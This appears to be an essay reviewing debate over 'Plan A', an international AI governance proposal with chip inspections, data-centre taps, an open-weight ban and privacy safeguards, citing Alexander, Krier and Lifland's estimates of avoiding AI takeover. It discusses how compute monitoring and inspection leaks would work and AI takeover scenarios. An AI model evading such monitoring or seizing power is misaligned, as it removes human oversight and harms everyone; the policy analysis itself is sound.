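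Alexander, a psychiatrist, estimates the indirect harm by comparing AI chips with controlled drugs such as Xanax. Factories that make these drugs must register with the government and submit to inspection, pharmacies must prove that they are secure, and every sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors in the state can read. He finds these rules extremely annoying and blames them for missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most people who don't make Xanax have hardly noticed the rules. He expects Plan A to move the chip industry from the middle of American industries in regulatory annoyance to about the 95th percentile. That figure came from a chip expert he consulted, and his own guess was the 75th.

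The comparison works well for factories and data centres. Governments already inspect many kinds of factory without putting the public under surveillance, and chip factories are few and large. It is less reassuring about customers, because the drug database, which grew out of rules for handling pills safely, lists patients by name, and investigators have wanted to search it. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that the Drug Enforcement Administration needed a warrant to see Oregon's prescription records. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2017 without settling whether the Constitution required a warrant.

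Alexander also argues that people already accept worse. He mentions the January rule on chip exports to China, the monitoring of ordinary bank payments, and the OpenAI employees who debated whether to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. He knew of no critic of Plan A who had commented on the January rule, and his complaint that the critics are inconsistent is fair. But he goes too far when he says that only Plan A could end the monitoring of chatbots. A legislature could require zero data retention without any treaty on chips, and the plan itself would keep the software that checks requests and cap the hardware that runs without records.

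By Alexander's count, the plan has three real costs to freedom:

- much heavier regulation of one industry;
- a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware;
- the ban on new open-weight models.

He thinks the ban might make little difference, because leading models could cost $10 billion to train by 2030 and few companies would give one away. But he is less confident than the authors that published algorithms would make up for it. A less idealistic government could pass the ban without the duty to publish. Americans might not be able to turn to foreign AIs either, since foreign companies generally comply when Washington orders them to block American users.

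### What a tap on the answers could reveal

The LessWrong reviewer objects that the plan would expose people's data to governments, a problem the drug comparison leaves out. If businesses, engineers and politicians work through AI, as the scenario predicts, nearly everything they think about will pass through a data centre. The plan would put optical taps there to confirm that nobody was secretly training a model and, on the reviewer's reading, governments would have physical access to the traffic as plain text. The reviewer compares this with giving officials access to every file on one's computer, and asks for an example of such universal oversight that people now consider justified.

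Alexander asks what it takes to know where the chips are and how much computing they do, while the reviewer asks what a government could read once the chips were together in monitored buildings. They can both be right, because counting chips reveals almost nothing about the people who use them, but a tap on the building's cables may capture everything they type.

How much the tap reveals depends on how the inspections are designed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes an arrangement like that of Cankaya and colleagues, in which inspectors receive only hashes. But one of Plan A's authors has written that only the inspecting side needs to trust the computers that repeat a sample of the work. In that case, the inspectors' own machines would process whatever users had written.

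A LessWrong contributor who worked through this scheme concluded that sensitive user information would probably leak. The author agreed that leaks were a potential problem and wanted to add how small they could be made to the list of unsolved questions. Engineers have estimated that they could seal the machines well enough to limit leaks to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, stealing a model with a trillion parameters would take 250 years, but a thief could copy about 10.8 million characters of text a day, or some 3,600 conversations of 500 words. A dishonest inspector could therefore copy a few thousand conversations of his choice, though not everyone's.

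The reviewer also objects that nothing would enforce privacy. If China hid chips, the United States could halt Chinese computing, and China could do the same to the United States. But if either government read its own citizens' conversations, the other would have no penalty to apply and little reason to want one. The reviewer writes that, on privacy, Plan A offers "a hope, which is not a plan."

The plan also has no procedure for deciding what AI companies may do. In one episode, a Chinese company starts to develop an AI that learns on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two countries' leaders "yell at each other" until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides. An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, preferred to let countries handle cases as they arose, and would accept a better proposal. This flexibility may suit diplomats, but it does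 not suit a company or researcher who wants to know in advance what is legal. Yudkowsky defended state force on the condition that people could know this.

The reviewer also worries that a government might halt the chips for reasons unrelated to safety. China might decide that it depended less on AI than the United States did and would gain if both lost it. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows clearly whether missiles are on their way, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The author did not address this point directly, but conceded that if China caught up with the United States, the argument that it would want the deal would be much weaker.

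### The same plan without the protections

The author asked whether surveillance would be any better without Plan A, rather than defending the privacy caps. In the scenario's other branches, the United States sabotages China's AI programme, the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, or everybody races. The author argued that in these branches fewer companies and countries would have the best AIs, and the public would see less of how they were trained or regulated. Only an indefinite shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S, could plausibly be less frightening in this respect.

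The author then offered to give up two of the disputed features, saying that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of private use. When someone said that open-weight models would let terrorists engineer pandemics, the author agreed that they probably would eventually, but thought that defences of the kind Buterin favours might prevent the worst.

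Another commenter replied that the plan's written terms hardly matter. For any plan that avoids both an AI takeover and a concentration of power, the commenter argued, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the people who carry it out keep the power. Governments able to adopt Plan A could also adopt it without zero retention, and would have every reason to prefer that version. Rivalry between governments would not prevent this, because they could agree to shut everyone else out. A very alert public could in theory insist on the protections, but the commenter was deeply pessimistic about that and thought even a complete shutdown was more feasible.

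The author answered that concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far better than one global dictator. But the author also agreed that advanced AI concentrates power by default and that resisting this would be very hard. When critics objected that governments might drop the protections, the author replied that the same could happen under any other plan. That is true, but people would be more exposed under Plan A. A government that raced ahead could also spy on AI users, but under Plan A the means of surveillance would already be in place and people would have lost the most reliable way to avoid it.

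Some defenders doubt that this is much of a change. One pointed out that the US government can in theory already read conversations with commercial chatbots and with open-weight models on rented servers. The only new loss would be running capable models at home, which few people do. If companies in many countries had similar AIs, they might compete by proving that they did not spy. European governments sharing an AI service would each check that the others could not read their secrets, and private customers might be able to use the same service.

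The reviewer answered that open weights protect more than just the hobbyists who run them. A medium-sized company can keep a model on its own servers, and small providers can specialise in privacy. The reviewer compared this to encryption. If enough ordinary people use encryption, using it does not mark anyone as a suspect, and everyone else can switch to it when they need to. The reviewer did not expect Europe, China or the United States to care enough about privacy to compete over it.

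Another participant noted that American authorities can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations when they have good reason to suspect that these contain evidence of wrongdoing. Officials without such a reason would have to lie to a third party to get the data, whereas Plan A would give them access to it through the hardware. For anyone who thinks that suspicion should come before a search, this difference matters more than whether the government could get the data some other way.

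Both sides made concessions over open weights. The defender accepted that without them people would lose some real privacy. The reviewer put the chance that people could still run leading models at home throughout an intelligence explosion at "pretty low" even without Plan A, but saw no reason to stop fighting for that ability. The defender still objected that the review made Plan A look uniquely bad when governments would probably ban open weights anyway.

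### Krier's objection to the state

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes and answers nine objections published by Krier, an AI company employee who used to work for the UK government. He mainly objects that the plan treats concentrating power as something only companies do. He argues that the worst horrors of the past usually depended on the machinery of the state. In his view, network taps and the ability to shut down 90 percent of training compute would strengthen that machinery, and the inspections would catch governments that cheated on the deal but not those that abused it. He would continue to rely on trial and error, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biological weapons.

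Plan A's reply to the "surveillance state" objection is that the US government already has most of these powers. It can see into data centres, take control of a company's production under the Defense Production Act, and use export controls to block a model. The taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see now. The companies would stay private, and more companies in more countries would be able to compete.

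This is a strong answer about how companies build AI. A government that secretly ordered a company to train propaganda into its models would have trouble hiding the order if the company had to publish its training code. It is a weak answer about users, because the code would not show whether an official had read somebody's conversation. Plan A focuses on letting citizens watch the powerful, while Krier is concerned with the powerful watching citizens, and the same taps could allow both.

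One reader also objected to the claim that the government can do these things already, arguing that a president who forces a company to cooperate loses political support and may lose in court. Officials who can use a power every day without asking anyone have more power, even if they get the same data. In the discussion that followed, an author conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects it to go badly. The author defended tradable permits as the "maximally libertarian" way to limit computing power, but acknowledged that they are harder to use for limits on new algorithms.

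Krier also mocked a proposed "heavy tax on AI persuasion". The authors admitted they did not love the idea and wanted someone to find a better version. The proposal deserves more attention than either side gave it, because officials could not tell a persuasive answer from an informative one without reading both, and a libertarian would regard the tax as a penalty on speech.

The authors also described Plan A as closer to requiring open source than to banning it, which Krier thought misleading because the plan bans open weights. They replied that the main benefit of open-source software is that people can inspect it, and that training code is easier to inspect than the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Some readers with technical experience disagreed about which is more useful to an auditor. Regardless of which is better for auditing, only the weights let people run a model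 on their own computers without being watched.

### Dictatorship without the plan

Alexander argues that leaving AI unregulated could itself lead to tyranny. If nobody regulates AI and it doesn't take over by itself, he expects one company to win the race and collect much of the income that now goes to workers. The company's government would then merge with it, seize it or be taken over by it. In each case, a few people would control the technology everybody else depended on. Plan A would instead produce ten to fifteen companies in three to five countries with roughly equal AIs, and legislatures would have a decade to write rules that preserved their own power. He complains that critics treat any risk from the plan as unacceptable but treat the power of AI companies as speculative.

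Krier disputes the premise because he doubts that AI profits will go mainly to a few laboratories. Critics had also argued in 2023 that a control regime could itself be the permanent tyranny. Hamamoto reproduces estimates relevant to the disagreement by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, who says he is very much not confident in their precision.

| Course of action | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
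|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 72% | 42% |
| Sabotage of China by physical attack | 50% | 25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% |
| Full-speed race | 25% | 10% |

Lifland's numbers imply that, if a great future requires avoiding a takeover, Plan A leaves a 30 percent chance that people avoid a takeover but still get a disappointing future, compared with 15 percent for the race. Some of those disappointing futures would be dictatorships. Plan A makes this kind of human failure about twice as likely simply because it avoids a takeover in more scenarios, which leaves more in which people can fail.

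Someone who considers permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction should still prefer Plan A on these figures, since it makes a great future four times as likely. She should prefer the race only if fewer than about one in seven of the worlds that escaped a takeover under Plan A turned out well, because a seventh of 72 percent is roughly the 10 percent chance of a great future that the race offers. By Lifland's figures, the share is nearly three in five. The commenter who expects governments to drop the protections is in effect arguing that it is far lower. Neither Lifland nor the commenter has much evidence, because no government has ever held such powers over so useful a technology.

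### Beginning before the danger is obvious

Some critics think the restrictions are too severe to adopt while the danger from superintelligence remains unclear. Alexander replies that nobody expects governments to adopt them until the danger is clear. Even in the scenario, the plan is politically impossible until 2028 or 2029. Until then, he wants supporters to spread the idea and take "low-risk, reversible steps" that would make decisive action possible later. He also expects governments to impose most of the plan's burdens anyway for worse reasons, for example by banning open-weight models after schoolchildren make deepfakes of their classmates.

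According to Hamamoto, five of Plan A's authors put the chance of the plan happening at between 3 and 15 percent, and of a full-speed race at between 25 and 50 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, has since explained on Lawfare's podcast why he changed his estimate. He also testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

Alexander's reply addresses the timing of the law but not of the equipment. He says that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop, and he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. Bostrom faced the same difficulty with his panopticon, which would be useless in an emergency unless somebody had built it beforehand. Developing a tap in a laboratory is reversible because nobody has to install it, but a government that decides to act in a crisis will install whatever works by then. If engineers have finished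 a tap that exposes users' text and are still testing one that passes on only hashes, the government will probably choose the first and promise to replace it later.
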